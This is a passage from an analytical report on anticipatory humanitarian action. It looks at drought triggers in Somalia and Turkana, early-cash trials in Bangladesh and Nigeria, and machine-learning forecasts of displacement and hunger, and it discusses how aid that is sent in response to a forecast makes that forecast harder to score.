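This problem arose the first time the UN's trigger for Somalia was met. Under the *Anticipatory Action Plan for Drought in Somalia* (2020), the release of money depends on projections that FSNAU makes with FEWS NET. The projections must show more than 20 percent of the population in Phase 3 (Crisis) or worse. They must also show either that group growing by a further 5 percent or at least 2.5 percent of the population in Phase 4 (Emergency) or worse.

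OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021), a summary by the UN's humanitarian office, groups the conditions this way. The plan itself joined them with "and" and "or" without showing which belonged together, and the grouping can decide whether money is released. FSNAU's *Up to 2.1 million people in Somalia face acute food insecurity Crisis* (2020), published that September, projected that 17 percent of the population would be in Phase 3 or worse at the end of the year, and 3.2 percent in Phase 4. These figures fall short of the trigger on OCHA's reading, but they would have released money if the 2.5 percent condition were enough by itself.

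On 19 June 2020 Mark Lowcock, then the UN's emergency relief coordinator, activated the plan and agreed to release up to $15 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). FSNAU and FEWS NET had projected that 3.5 million people would be in Phase 3 or worse between July and September, three times as many as at the start of the year. The plan was for drought, but the causes this time were desert locusts, floods and Covid-19, so officials had to decide whether it applied. *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, a working paper on the lessons of the pilot, found that the lack of a trigger specific to drought made it unclear what to do when the food insecurity threshold was crossed.

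FSNAU's surveys in July and August found about 1.3 million people in Phase 3 or worse, 2.2 million fewer than the 3.5 million projected. These surveys can't be used to score the projection directly, because UN Somalia (2020) had described 3.5 million as the number to expect "without sustained humanitarian assistance", and assistance had continued.

The released money can explain very little of the gap. The World Food Programme's cash project under the release started on 20 July, after the assessment had begun. Other aid was much larger and came earlier. According to FEWS NET's *Below-average gu harvest, COVID-19, and deyr forecast drive Crisis (IPC Phase 3)* (2020), food aid reached 2.2 million people in May, before the trigger fired.

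All of the aid together probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. FSNAU reported that an average of 1.85 million people received food aid each month from April to August, and that government safety nets helped about 400,000. The total is 2.25 million, almost exactly the size of the gap. Aid could account for all of the gap only if nearly everyone who received it would have been in Phase 3 without it and stayed out of Phase 3 with it. Some recipients were surely among the 1.3 million people still in crisis, and others would have stayed out of crisis without aid. These are monthly averages, so the number of different people helped may have been higher, but the calculation suggests that the projection was also too high for other reasons.

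Analysts named some of the reasons hunger was less severe than expected. Livestock exports and money sent home by relatives fell less than they had expected, and the campaign against locusts limited the damage. In FAO's announcement of the results, the UN's Adam Abdelmoula said that the shocks had not caused the expected hunger "partly due to" the aid.

CERF made a stronger claim in its report on the release. FSNAU had projected 2.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse for late 2020, and an assessment in January 2021 found 1.6 million. The report concludes from the difference that the allocation "helped prevent 500,000 people from facing severe food insecurity". Comparing the two figures makes some sense, because FSNAU had no information on planned food aid and left it out of the projection. But the conclusion assumes that the projection was exactly right, only months after the same analysts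 had overestimated by far more than aid alone could plausibly explain. It also credits the whole difference to a fund that supplied $15 million of the $206 million in the response. According to the report, the release helped to raise most of the rest, but its answer to a question about whether CERF's money improved fundraising from others is only "partially".

People who received the aid had mixed views of it. OCHA's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021) asked them how strongly they would recommend it to a friend, from 0 to 10. The average was between 4.6 and 5.1, although 70 percent said that the aid had improved their lives. The evaluators concluded that help should have come earlier, and that food insecurity might not be the best trigger for such a broad package. Locust control, for example, has to start before the swarms multiply,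 and hunger projections are only an indirect guide to when that is.

The forecast reached the trigger's threshold again in February 2021. CERF released $20 million after experts predicted that 2.65 million people, or 21.5 percent of the population, could be in Phase 3 or worse between April and June. That percentage implies a population of 12.3 million, which matches FSNAU's tables. But CERF had described the 3.5 million people in the 2020 projection as 22 percent, which implies a population of about 16 million. If CERF had used 16 million in both years, the 2021 projection would have been about 17 percent, too low to activate the trigger. The 2020 projection would have been 28 percent if CERF had used 12.3 million in both years.

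The 2021 money went out early in the drought that led to the Famine projection of 2022, so acting was probably right. But the trigger did not end the arguments about when to act. Lentz and Maxwell (2022), in *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?*, write that in December 2021, during a third poor rainy season, decision-makers still could not agree whether it was time for anticipatory action. About $40 million, or 4 percent of the UN's appeal for Somalia, had gone to anticipatory action that year.

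### The Red Cross protocol of 2024

The Red Cross protocol for Somalia addresses the confusion of 2020 by requiring a drought forecast as well as a food insecurity projection. The *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia*, by HeiGIT, the Heidelberg institute that helped build the trigger, describes the calculation.

The drought part of the trigger uses a rainfall index that compares 12 months of rain in a district with the 42-year average. The index must be forecast to fall below −1, which is roughly the driest sixth of years. The food part uses an index built from projected IPC phases. Each person counts as 1 in a Phase 3 area, 3 in a Phase 4 area and 6 in a Phase 5 area, and the total is divided by the district's population. A district reaches the threshold of 0.7 if 70 percent of its people live in Phase 3 areas, or if 24 percent live in Phase 4 areas. The designers expect about 90 days between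 activation and the worst effects, and each district can trigger only once a year.

On 28 January 2025 the Somali Red Crescent announced that four regions (Bari, Mudug, Sool and Togdheer) had met the thresholds. It received 373,102 Swiss francs (about $410,000), according to Anticipation Hub's *The Somali Red Crescent Society activates its Early Action Protocol for Drought* (2025).

The rainfall part is a hazard forecast, so scorers can judge it in the ordinary way. This also narrows down what a quiet season means:

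| Rain after activation | Hunger after activation | What scorers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Severe | The drought forecast was right, and the aid was not enough |
| Fails | Mild | The drought forecast was right; either aid averted a crisis or families would have coped |
| Adequate | Mild | The drought forecast was wrong, and the drought aid was probably in vain |
| Adequate | Severe | The drought forecast was wrong, and something else caused the hunger |

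Only the second row still mixes averted crises with actions in vain. If the trigger used food insecurity alone, the second and third rows would look the same.

The extra condition makes the protocol miss hunger with causes other than drought. Somalia had heavy rains and floods in 2020, so this protocol would probably have released no aid. That might have been reasonable for a drought plan, but the people hit by locusts and floods would have needed another plan.

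The thresholds are less well supported. HeiGIT says the designers chose them for the best balance of hits and false alarms in the past. If relief had reduced the effects of some of those earlier droughts, the tests would have counted correct warnings as false alarms and pushed the thresholds too high. The designers also tuned the thresholds on FEWS NET's projections but switched in March 2025 to the IPC's, which Seyffer and colleagues found tend to be lower in Somalia.

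The January activation was a chance to learn how well the aid worked, but the planned follow-up survey of people who had received aid was disrupted. The IFRC's May 2025 update attributed this to a lack of spare parts, which also prevented the Red Crescent from repairing a borehole.

### Turkana: a trigger that never fired

In Turkana, a dry county in northern Kenya, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid charity, spent six months preparing for a drought or flood that never came. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that a team of eight assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and monitored government forecasts, which would trigger a cash payment to each household if they reached a threshold. The forecasts never reached it, so the IRC made no payments. The programme cost about $112,000.

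This is the easiest of the three forecasts to score. No cash went out, so the programme could not have changed what happened, and no disaster followed, which makes the forecast a correct rejection. But one correct rejection is weak evidence that the trigger works, because a threshold too high ever to be met would have produced the same result. To rule that out, the IRC would have to test the threshold against past years and count how often it would have been met and how many droughts and floods it would have missed.

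The preparation cost about $86 per household, and families benefit from it only if the trigger fires. If the trigger fires in one six-month period out of four, the preparation is worthwhile when the benefit of early cash to each household exceeds the cash and its delivery cost by at least $345. If it fires in one period out of ten, the benefit must exceed them by about $860. These figures would be lower if the programme continued, because some of the preparation would also serve later seasons.

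This standing cost affects whether the system is worth building, but not the probability at which an agency should act. The IRC spends the money on registering households whether or not it later sends the cash, so the threshold is still $C/(eL)$. An agency that acts only on forecasts exactly at its threshold breaks even on average, which leaves nothing to cover the standing cost. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, an activation at 0.7 gains 15 on average. If such a forecast comes once every three seasons, keeping the system ready is worthwhile only if it costs at most 5 a season.

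The Somali protocol has these costs too, as in Turkana. According to the IFRC's summary, it allocates 157,431 francs to readiness and supplies stored in advance, and 373,102 to early action. About 30 percent of the budget was therefore due before anyone knew whether a drought was coming.

### How much money depends on triggers

Labeille and Kirby estimate that anticipatory action makes up less than half a percent of humanitarian funding. In 2024, a group of donors and aid agencies called on donors to aim for at least 5 percent. FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026) puts all pre-arranged finance, a wider category that includes insurance, at under 2 percent.

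On 12 November 2026, six UN agencies launched the platform that FAO describes. It aims to secure more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people from climate shocks and natural hazards. The World Food Programme, the UN's largest user of such finance, has helped secure nearly $211 million this year, according to UN News' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026). OCHA and UNICEF have already insured their anticipatory programmes so that money is available even in a year with several disasters.

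An insurer that covers such a programme mainly needs to know how often the trigger will fire, which it can estimate from past forecasts. The agencies that pay the premium also need to know how much harm the aid prevents each time.

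## Bangladesh and Nigeria: measuring what early cash changed

To measure how much harm its early aid prevents, an agency needs to know how similar people fared in the same flood without that aid. In Bangladesh in 2020, researchers had such a comparison group because of a shortcut in delivering mobile money. In north-east Nigeria in 2022, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) randomly assigned households to get cash before or after a flood, so its study measures the value of early aid over late aid.

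### The July 2020 flood in Bangladesh

The World Food Programme (WFP) had planned to send cash to poor households along the Jamuna river when forecasts showed an extreme flood coming. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage trigger. On 4 July, forecasts gave a more than 50 percent chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, the five-day forecast predicted water more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, and WFP released the money.

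Each of 23,434 households got 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. The money arrived on average seven days before the water peaked in the household's village. After the 2019 flood, cash from the same UN fund took about 100 days to arrive.

WFP had aimed to reach 40,000 households, but to save time it hired only one mobile money company, bKash. Households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing, and Pople and colleagues used them as the comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, they surveyed by phone 6,803 households that WFP had sent cash and 2,235 that it had not. In December they completed another 1,537 interviews in part of the area. The last column of the table is the average for unaided households plus the estimated effect of the cash.

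| | No cash | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Before and during the flood** | | |
| Did anything to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating (asked in December) | 29% | 11% |
| **After about three months** | | |
| Children ate three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Crop land lost, in square metres | 630 | 560 |
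| **After about five months** | | |
| Children ate three meals the day before | 87% | 84% (difference not significant) |
| Food consumption score, from 0 to 112 | 38.5 | 44.0 |

The cash had a large effect on hunger during the flood and modest effects on most other things. It had no clear effect on borrowing or hours worked. By December, the unaided households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction.

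Adults' diets followed the opposite pattern. The food consumption score, which measures how varied and nutritious a household's diet is, was almost the same in both groups after three months but 14 percent higher among cash recipients after five. Pople and colleagues see this as a lasting benefit, and it might be, since recipients still owned more goats and sheep than their neighbours in the autumn. But it is odd that enough money for two weeks of food would affect adults' diets only after five months, and the December survey was much smaller and used a new sample of recipients.

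### Checking a forecast of harm

Pople and colleagues compared the flood forecasts with river gauge readings and describe them as very accurate. The forecasts were less accurate for particular villages. The forecast peak at the gauge was 17 July, but satellite images show that local peaks ranged from mid-July to the beginning of August.

The trigger did not include a forecast of hunger, so take an invented one. Suppose a forecaster had said that without cash, 40 percent of households would have an adult who went a whole day without eating. Among the households that got cash, the figure was 11 percent, so the forecast looks 29 points too high. The unaided households make it possible to split that gap:

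$$40 - 11 = \underbrace{(40 - 29)}_{\text{forecast error: }11} + \underbrace{(29 - 11)}_{\text{effect of the cash: }18}$$

The split can change which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose a rival had forecast 15 percent. Judged against the households that got cash, the rival would be off by 4 points and the first forecaster by 29. But both forecasts were about unaided households, and judged against those, the rival would be off by 14 points and the first forecaster by 11.

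With both groups, scorers can also check both halves of a conditional forecast.

However, the thousands of interviews all concern one flood. If the forecaster was 11 points too high, the reason could be a habit of overestimating hunger or something peculiar to that July. Scorers would need unaided groups from several floods to tell which. Within one flood, they can check whether more people went hungry in the places where the forecaster expected more hunger.

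### Weaknesses of the comparison

The benchmark is reliable only if the two groups are similar. bKash accounts lapse after six months without use, or when someone changes a SIM card, and households whose accounts lapse may be poorer or less settled than their neighbours. If so, they would probably have suffered more in any flood. The 29 percent would then be too high for the recipients, and the estimated effect of the cash would be too large.

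Pople and colleagues had no survey from before the flood, so they could not compare the groups' incomes or wealth. The groups were similar in household size, housing and phone use, but 53 percent of unaided respondents had no schooling, compared with 51 percent of recipients. Among people without schooling, the effects on welfare were about the same as in the full sample. The effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, perhaps only because the sample was half the size.

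Two other problems probably push the benchmark down. The December survey, which produced the 29 percent, left out study areas where WFP sent post-flood cash, and WFP had chosen those areas partly because the flood hit them hard. A forecast of hunger for the whole area would therefore be scored against its less severely flooded parts. Also, 12 percent of the "unaided" households said they had received a WFP transfer. If they were right, the cash helped recipients more than the comparison of the two groups shows.

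Recipients and non-recipients lived in the same villages, so the cash could also have affected people who did not get it. Recipients may have shared food, leaving unaided households better off than if WFP had done nothing. Or recipients may have pushed up local prices, or neighbours may have resented being left out, leaving unaided households worse off, especially in life satisfaction. Pople and colleagues could not test for any of these effects. They think price effects were small because local markets are well connected to others.

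The largest effect depends on people recalling in December whether anyone had gone a day without eating in July. They also knew whether they had received money, which may have influenced their answers. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), reported that the cash made going a day without eating 36 percent less likely. The published figure is 62 percent. Both imply a large benefit, but anyone scoring a hunger forecast needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction.

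### Cash before or after the flood in Nigeria

The IRC worked in six villages near the Benue river in Adamawa, a state affected by the Boko Haram insurgency. It registered 2,095 households, chose 1,450 and divided them at random into two groups of 725. Every household received early warnings and one payment of 195,000 naira, about $400. One group got the money in late July 2022 and the other on 7 November. Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues (2023) analysed the results in *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience*. Because chance alone decided who got the money early, the trial avoids the main doubt about the Bangladesh study.

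The trigger combined river levels with a rainfall forecast. On 17 July, the water at one gauge had reached 6.33 metres, close to its flood level of 6.5. On 22 July, Nigeria's weather agency gave an 80 percent chance that the first ten days of August would be wetter than normal. The IRC began paying five days later, after flash floods had cut the road to three of the six villages.

This hazard forecast is harder to score than the one in Bangladesh. On 25 July, the river reached 5.71 metres at a second gauge, above the basin authority's flood level of 5.5 metres but below the national hydrological agency's 6.5 metres, so whether the reading counts as a flood depends on which threshold the scorer uses. The rain then stopped for up to 18 days and the river fell before the main flood came. Scorers would have to fix both the threshold and the time window in advance. Balana and colleagues' table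 of ten-day rainfall has no figure for the first ten days of August, so it can't be used to check the 80 percent forecast either.

The flood lasted so long that the second payment came about two months late, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Researchers then surveyed both groups in December.

| December 2022 | Cash in July | Cash in November |
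|---|---|---|
| Acceptable food consumption | 94% | 94% |
| Food secure, judged by how people cope with shortages | 59% | 64% |
| Spent some of the cash on productive assets | 57% | 44% |
| Lost their whole crop, among those with crop losses | 40% | 47% |

Early recipients took about 0.17 more steps to prepare for the flood, such as harvesting early or storing food, on top of an average of about two. They were also more likely to spend some of the money on farm equipment or livestock. Food consumption, life satisfaction, and the number of animals they owned at the end did not differ significantly.

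The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), which summarises the study, also states that early cash made families less likely to skip meals, borrow or sell assets. The working paper gives little support for this. Balana and colleagues do not report an overall estimate of the effect on coping, and the simple percentages in the table are slightly better for the late group.

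The timing of the December survey may explain why the two groups ate equally well. The late group had received $400 about a month earlier, and the early group more than four months earlier. Nobody surveyed them in between, when only the early group had received the money. If that group ate better during the flood, the December survey would miss it.

Balana and colleagues suggest that the gap could also have narrowed because early recipients lent food or money to people in the late group, or because people in the late group saw their neighbours paid, expected to be next and spent accordingly.

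The IRC gave cash to every household in the study, because the households were already entitled to it after a disaster and the IRC considered withholding it unethical. The study therefore can't be used to check a forecast of harm without aid, or to measure how much the cash helped overall. The share of households with acceptable food consumption rose from about 36 percent in the spring to 94 percent in December, but some of the rise may be seasonal.

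The IRC's comparison is more useful, though, for an agency that would have sent aid anyway. Such an agency is choosing between early and late aid, so a forecast of harm without aid would overstate what acting early could prevent.

### Do early and late aid end up in the same place?

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, ran a larger test of early against late cash in Bangladesh and Nepal. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, which published the working paper, they randomly assigned whole villages to receive cash either within days of a flood or at the usual later time. Assigning whole villages avoids most of the sharing between the two groups that may have blurred the results in Nigeria. The researchers tested whether early cash makes people better off overall or only moves the benefit forward, and found overall gains in food security and psychological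 wellbeing.

In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the charity Mercy Corps, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) describe the same evidence less enthusiastically. Early recipients were better off at first, but the two groups quickly became alike once the other villages got their money. Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that the total gain from acting early may be "modest at best".

Both accounts can be right. Suppose 60 percent of families eat enough after a flood and cash raises this to 75 percent. One group gets cash immediately and stays at 75 percent. The other gets it four months later and then also reaches 75 percent. A survey after six months finds no difference, although the first group had four better months. If the first group had instead dropped back to 60 percent when the second group rose, early cash would only have changed when families benefited. Humphrey and Kurtz report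 that early recipients did not do worse later, which supports the first case. A single survey at the end can't distinguish between the two.

Humphrey and Kurtz think early cash has a different effect where a shock threatens people's livelihoods. In Mongolia, $236 paid before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid large livestock losses. In Nigeria, early cash led people to prepare and invest more. They suggest that whether early aid protects livelihoods may depend on how severe the coming shock is, whether the payment is large enough, and whether people have a clear period in which to act.

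These explanations are plausible but hard to separate. The Nigerian households faced a worse flood than those in the Bangladesh trial, but they also got about ten times as much money ($400 against $41). An FAO trial in Somalia isolated one of the factors by giving some families $210 at once before a drought and others the same sum in three monthly payments. Both approaches improved food security, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term.

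### The rest of the evidence

Most evaluations of anticipatory action are weaker than these trials. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises two reviews from 2025, one by WFP covering 16 quantitative studies and one by Start Network, a group of aid charities. Both found that people who received early aid ate better and resorted less often to harmful ways of coping. Early aid also often brought 1.5 to 2 times the return of aid after a shock, but the figures are hard to compare because researchers calculated returns so differently. Start Network found no study that followed households for more than six months, so it is unclear whether the livestock and tools people kept or bought made them better off in later years.

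Some evaluations compare people only with their own past. Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* (2025) describes cash that Start Network's members gave in Baidoa and Burhakaba between April and July 2023. The number of households with poor food consumption was 27 percent lower than in the region's figures from before the programme. But the famine danger of 2022 had been receding since the winter and grain had become cheaper, so some of those families would probably have eaten better anyway. In Ethiopia, people told evaluators that early cash had helped them cope better with the drought of late 2024 than with earlier ones, but they also said the earlier droughts had been worse.

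The Global Public Policy Institute, a German think tank, evaluated the German government's funding in *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, which calls the evidence that early action prevented harm "unambiguous". The evaluation drew on documents, 152 expert interviews, a survey of partner organisations, and discussions with communities in Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. These sources can show whether aid came on time and whether people valued it. But people who received aid can only guess what would have happened to them without it, and partner organisations have an interest in a positive finding.

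### When waiting is better

The similar results of early and late aid also affect the probability at which an agency should act. A trigger's usual threshold compares acting with doing nothing. If the agency would otherwise send the same aid after the flood, it has to compare the extra benefit of being early with the risk of paying people who are never flooded. Pople and colleagues make this argument in words. In symbols, let $p$ be the probability of a flood, $C$ the cost of the aid, $G$ the extra benefit of early over late aid if the flood comes, and $V$ the value of the aid to a family if it does not. Acting early is better when

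$$pG > (1-p)(C-V), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C-V}{C-V+G}.$$

Suppose $C$ is 20 and $V$ is 10. If being early is worth an extra 10, the agency should act at any probability above 0.5. If it is worth an extra 30, the threshold falls to 0.25. If it is worth only an extra 2, the threshold rises to 0.83. If early and late aid do the same amount of good in total, the agency should wait until it is certain of a flood. Savings also count towards $G$. The UN fund that paid for the Bangladesh cash reported that the cash cost half as much to deliver as the 2019 response.

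Neither study measured $V$, because floods followed both activations. Pople and colleagues argue that $V$ is well above zero, since poor families would spend the money on food in any year. Measuring it would require surveying families after an activation in vain and comparing those who got cash with similar families who did not.

The 2020 flood in Bangladesh was the second highest since 1989, and cash given before an ordinary flood could have quite a different effect. Studies of this kind also leave out seasons when the trigger never fired, like the one Labeille and Kirby describe in Turkana.

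## Machine-learning forecasts of displacement and food crises

The cash in Bangladesh depended on a forecast of the river's height, which comes from models of rain and flowing water. There are no similar equations for how many families will flee a district or go hungry in it, so researchers train models on past records to find which conditions tended to come before a crisis. But aid agencies were working throughout the years those records cover. A model trained on them therefore learns how bad things got with aid, and they might have been much worse without it.

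### Two models of displacement

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid charity, has built two machine-learning models that forecast displacement. Foresight forecasts, one to three years ahead, how many people from a country will be displaced, including refugees and asylum seekers abroad. The council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) lists 148 indicators from 18 sources, covering the economy, security, politics, the environment and society. AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement) forecasts the number of displaced people in a single province or district three to four months ahead. It uses data on conflict, food insecurity, vegetation and underweight in the area and its neighbours.

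Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, tested AHEAD on past data. They picked a date, trained the model only on earlier data, forecast displacement four months after that date and compared the forecast with the official count. They did this for seven dates in each of Burkina Faso's 45 provinces.

| | Foresight | AHEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts checked | 214, in 26 countries | 315, in Burkina Faso |
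| Average error | 19% | 15% |
| Average error of a simpler method | 23% (aid agencies' plans, in 123 cases) | 21% (assuming no change) |
| Forecasts that were too low | 60% | 52% |

The plans are a weak baseline for judging Foresight, because agencies have no consistent method for estimating displacement in them and about 70 percent of the plans underestimated it. Comparing AHEAD with a forecast of no change is more informative. Most displaced people stay displaced for months or years, so that forecast is often nearly right, and AHEAD improves on it modestly.

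Both models do worst when displacement jumps. In the quarter of cases with the largest relative increases, AHEAD's average error was 34 percent. Foresight's forecasts for Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 did not account for the Russian invasion because they used data only up to the year before. In its *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020), the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data had already pointed out that Foresight assumes past conditions will continue, and had asked the Council for guidance on handling false alarms and misses.

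Kjærum and Madsen examined how often an agency would make the right choice if it acted on AHEAD's forecasts. If the agency acted whenever the model forecast at least 1,200 more displaced people, it would make the right choice 69 percent of the time, miss a rise 17 percent of the time and act on a false alarm 14 percent of the time. At a threshold of 10,000, it would act only 12 percent of the time and make the right choice 90 percent of the time.

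That does not make 10,000 the better threshold, because large rises are rare and an agency that never acted would also be right most of the time. If the 10 percent of wrong choices are half false alarms and half misses, large rises happened in 12 percent of cases, and never acting would have been right 88 percent of the time.

A similar problem affects a warning sign the Council took from interviews in the Sahel: whether people felt able to move around freely. It correctly predicted 81 percent of the time whether a district would be among the most violent quarter the following month. But if a quarter of cases count as violent, always predicting "not violent" is right 75 percent of the time.

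### Scoring the world forecast

Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* reported the Council's forecast that displacement would grow by 4.2 million people in 2025 and another 2.5 million in 2026. The UN's count instead fell from 123.2 million to 117.8 million by the end of 2025, though the two can't be compared directly because the forecast covers only 27 countries.

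Egeland (2026), in *117.8 million people displaced*, attributed much of the fall to people going back against their will, including millions whom Pakistan and Iran returned to Afghanistan. Successful aid was not the reason for the fall. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026) recorded that Sudan had 2.4 million fewer internally displaced people than a year before, mainly because families returned to areas where fighting had eased. It also recorded 1.7 million new movements within the country.

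The Council had forecast 2.1 million more displaced Sudanese by the end of 2026. A scorer who checks only the total will see a large error, even though fighting did drive many people out. The error counts against the model because the model forecasts the total, but it is an error about returns. Scorers could separate errors about returns from errors about flight if the Council also published how many people it expected to flee and how many to go home.

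In April 2026 the Council forecast another 4.2 million displaced people by the end of 2027. Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027* notes that the forecast leaves out people fleeing the war in the Middle East, because the Council used data only up to the end of 2025.

### Akobo and Dédougou

The Council first acted on AHEAD's forecasts in Akobo, a county in South Sudan where the Lou Nuer and the Murle fight in cycles of cattle raids, abductions and revenge. Staff would start assessing needs when the model forecast at least 1,000 more displaced people. They would start talks between the communities when people also began moving in from the edges of town or felt unsafe there. Local peace committees had chosen these warning signs. If raids and killings increased and young men disappeared from the markets, staff would also warn families and put relief supplies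 in place.

In mid-May 2024 the model forecast that 1,500 people would flee over the next three months, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025). The Council paid for talks between the communities. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* concludes that these efforts reduced violence and averted displacement, saving up to €600,000, or up to €6.60 for every euro spent. ACLED, which supplies the model's conflict data, puts the number of displacements prevented at 2,800 in *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement*.

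The forecast of 1,500 displacements is inconsistent with the figure of 2,800 prevented by the talks, because the talks can't have prevented more displacements than would have happened without them. If both figures cover the same period, either the forecast was too low by almost half or the talks prevented at most 1,500 displacements. The larger figure may cover a longer period.

The difference also affects the savings. If the figures for savings and people come from the same calculation, the project cost about €91,000 and saved about €214 for each person who did not have to flee. If 1,500 people avoided having to flee, the project would save about €3.50 per euro spent, and it would break even at 425 people.

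None of these accounts describes a comparison area where the same warning signs appeared and nobody held talks. In *Lessons learned*, Easton-Calabria (2024) evaluated the pilot with qualitative research, which can't replace such a comparison. According to CSRF's *Akobo*, the county had 14,872 internally displaced people in September 2024, down 2,466 from a year earlier. The drop is consistent with success, but eight of those twelve months came before the talks.

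Any peace in Akobo was also temporary. *Renewed Fighting in Akobo Drives Severe Humanitarian Crisis in South Sudan* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) reported that a conflict that began in December 2025 had caused mass displacement there.

The Council's other pilot, in Dédougou, Burkina Faso, is much easier to score. In 2024 the model forecast a large influx of displaced people into the area. Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo (2025), in *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement*, describe how staff and local committees prepared the host communities, stored household goods and identified housing sites. These preparations would not stop people from fleeing violence elsewhere, so scorers can compare the forecast with the number of arrivals, much as they would compare a river forecast with a gauge reading. The World Food Programme reports that the pilot cut the average response time from 80 days to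 40.

Agencies are now using the model more widely. The Council's programme covers seven countries until the end of 2027, and WFP is testing the forecasts in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan. The Carnegie Corporation's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026) describes a grant to extend the approach to Nigeria and Colombia.

### Why displacement counts can go up or down

Humanitarian aid rarely stops a war, so acting on most displacement forecasts is less likely to change the outcome than acting on hunger forecasts. According to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, the Council tries to prevent displacement where communities fight in recognisable cycles and local peace committees still function, as in parts of Ethiopia and South Sudan. In Myanmar it concentrates on helping people move more safely, and in Burkina Faso, Niger and Yemen on preparing for arrivals. Ordinary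 scoring is reasonable in these last four countries, but in Ethiopia or South Sudan it can count prevented displacement as a false alarm.

Action before a natural disaster often increases the number of recorded displacements, because IDMC counts an evacuation as a displacement. Cuba evacuated 735,000 people before Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. No deaths were reported, and about 2,700 people were still displaced at the end of the year. Chile recorded about 1.5 million displacements after a tsunami alert that caused no large-scale destruction. A forecast of mass displacement in either country would have come true because officials acted on a warning.

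Whether the forecast looks right therefore depends on whether scorers count movements or people still displaced. Cuba evacuated 144,000 people before the weaker Hurricane Oscar in 2024, and about 37,000 remained displaced at the end of that year. Melissa caused five times as many movements as Oscar, but Oscar left almost fourteen times as many people still displaced.

Aid can also change how many displaced people officials know about. After violence broke out in the Indian state of Manipur in 2023, IDMC estimated 66,000 displacements across four states from public statements and news reports. District officials then registered people in relief camps to organise aid, and those records raised the figure for Manipur alone to almost 78,000. A forecast of 78,000 would at first have seemed too high, although nobody else fled before the figure was revised.

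Cuts in aid have the opposite effect. In 2025, the UN's migration agency ran fewer rounds of displacement tracking in 19 of the 26 countries where it had worked the year before, and none in 11 of them. Where IDMC has neither up-to-date figures nor confirmation from partners, it generally assumes that people displaced by conflict have found a solution within a year of the last reliable update. The recorded number of displaced people can therefore fall without anyone going home.

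| Action | New displacements recorded | People recorded as still displaced later |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that prevent fighting | Fewer | Fewer |
| Supplies stored where people will arrive | Little change | Little change |
| Evacuation before a storm | More | Few, if homes survive |
| Registration in camps | More | More |
| Cuts to surveys | Fewer | Fewer, or an outdated number |

A forecast can also make people flee. Kjærum and Madsen warn that families who hear of a predicted attack may leave early or sell their belongings, and that an armed group might use the prediction to strike first. The Council therefore delays its riskier steps, including sharing information with communities, until local warning signs match the model's forecast.

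### What food crisis models learn from

Food aid affects hunger more directly than it affects displacement, and it has shaped the records researchers use to train hunger models. In 2019, Erin Lentz and colleagues trained a model on 2010–11 household surveys from Malawi and data on food prices, rainfall and geography. Its predictions for 2013 identified 83 to 99 percent of the hungriest groups of villages, depending on the measure of hunger. The existing early warning system identified at most 10 percent.

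Later teams predicted IPC phases over larger areas. In 2023, Ananth Balashankar and colleagues found that adding 11.2 million news articles improved forecasts of FEWS NET's phases up to a year ahead. In 2024, Tim Busker and colleagues trained a model on FEWS NET's phases in the Horn of Africa. Eight months ahead, it did about as well as FEWS NET's analysts in herding areas but clearly worse in areas that depend on crops. The same year, Joschka Herteux and colleagues forecast how many people in parts of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen would lack enough food over the next 60 days.

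All of these models are trained on hunger as surveyors or analysts recorded it, after any aid had arrived. Take the same odds as before for a district in drought, a 0.7 chance of an emergency without aid and 0.2 with it. In past droughts, agencies reached 80 percent of such districts, so the records show emergencies in

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.30$$

of them. A model that uses rainfall and prices but has no information on aid will learn to forecast 0.30 for a district in drought.

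On those records, a forecast of 0.30 has the lowest possible expected Brier score, 0.21. A forecast of 0.70, the true risk without aid, has an expected score of 0.37. A researcher who chose between models by their scores would therefore reject the one that correctly estimates the risk to a district without aid.

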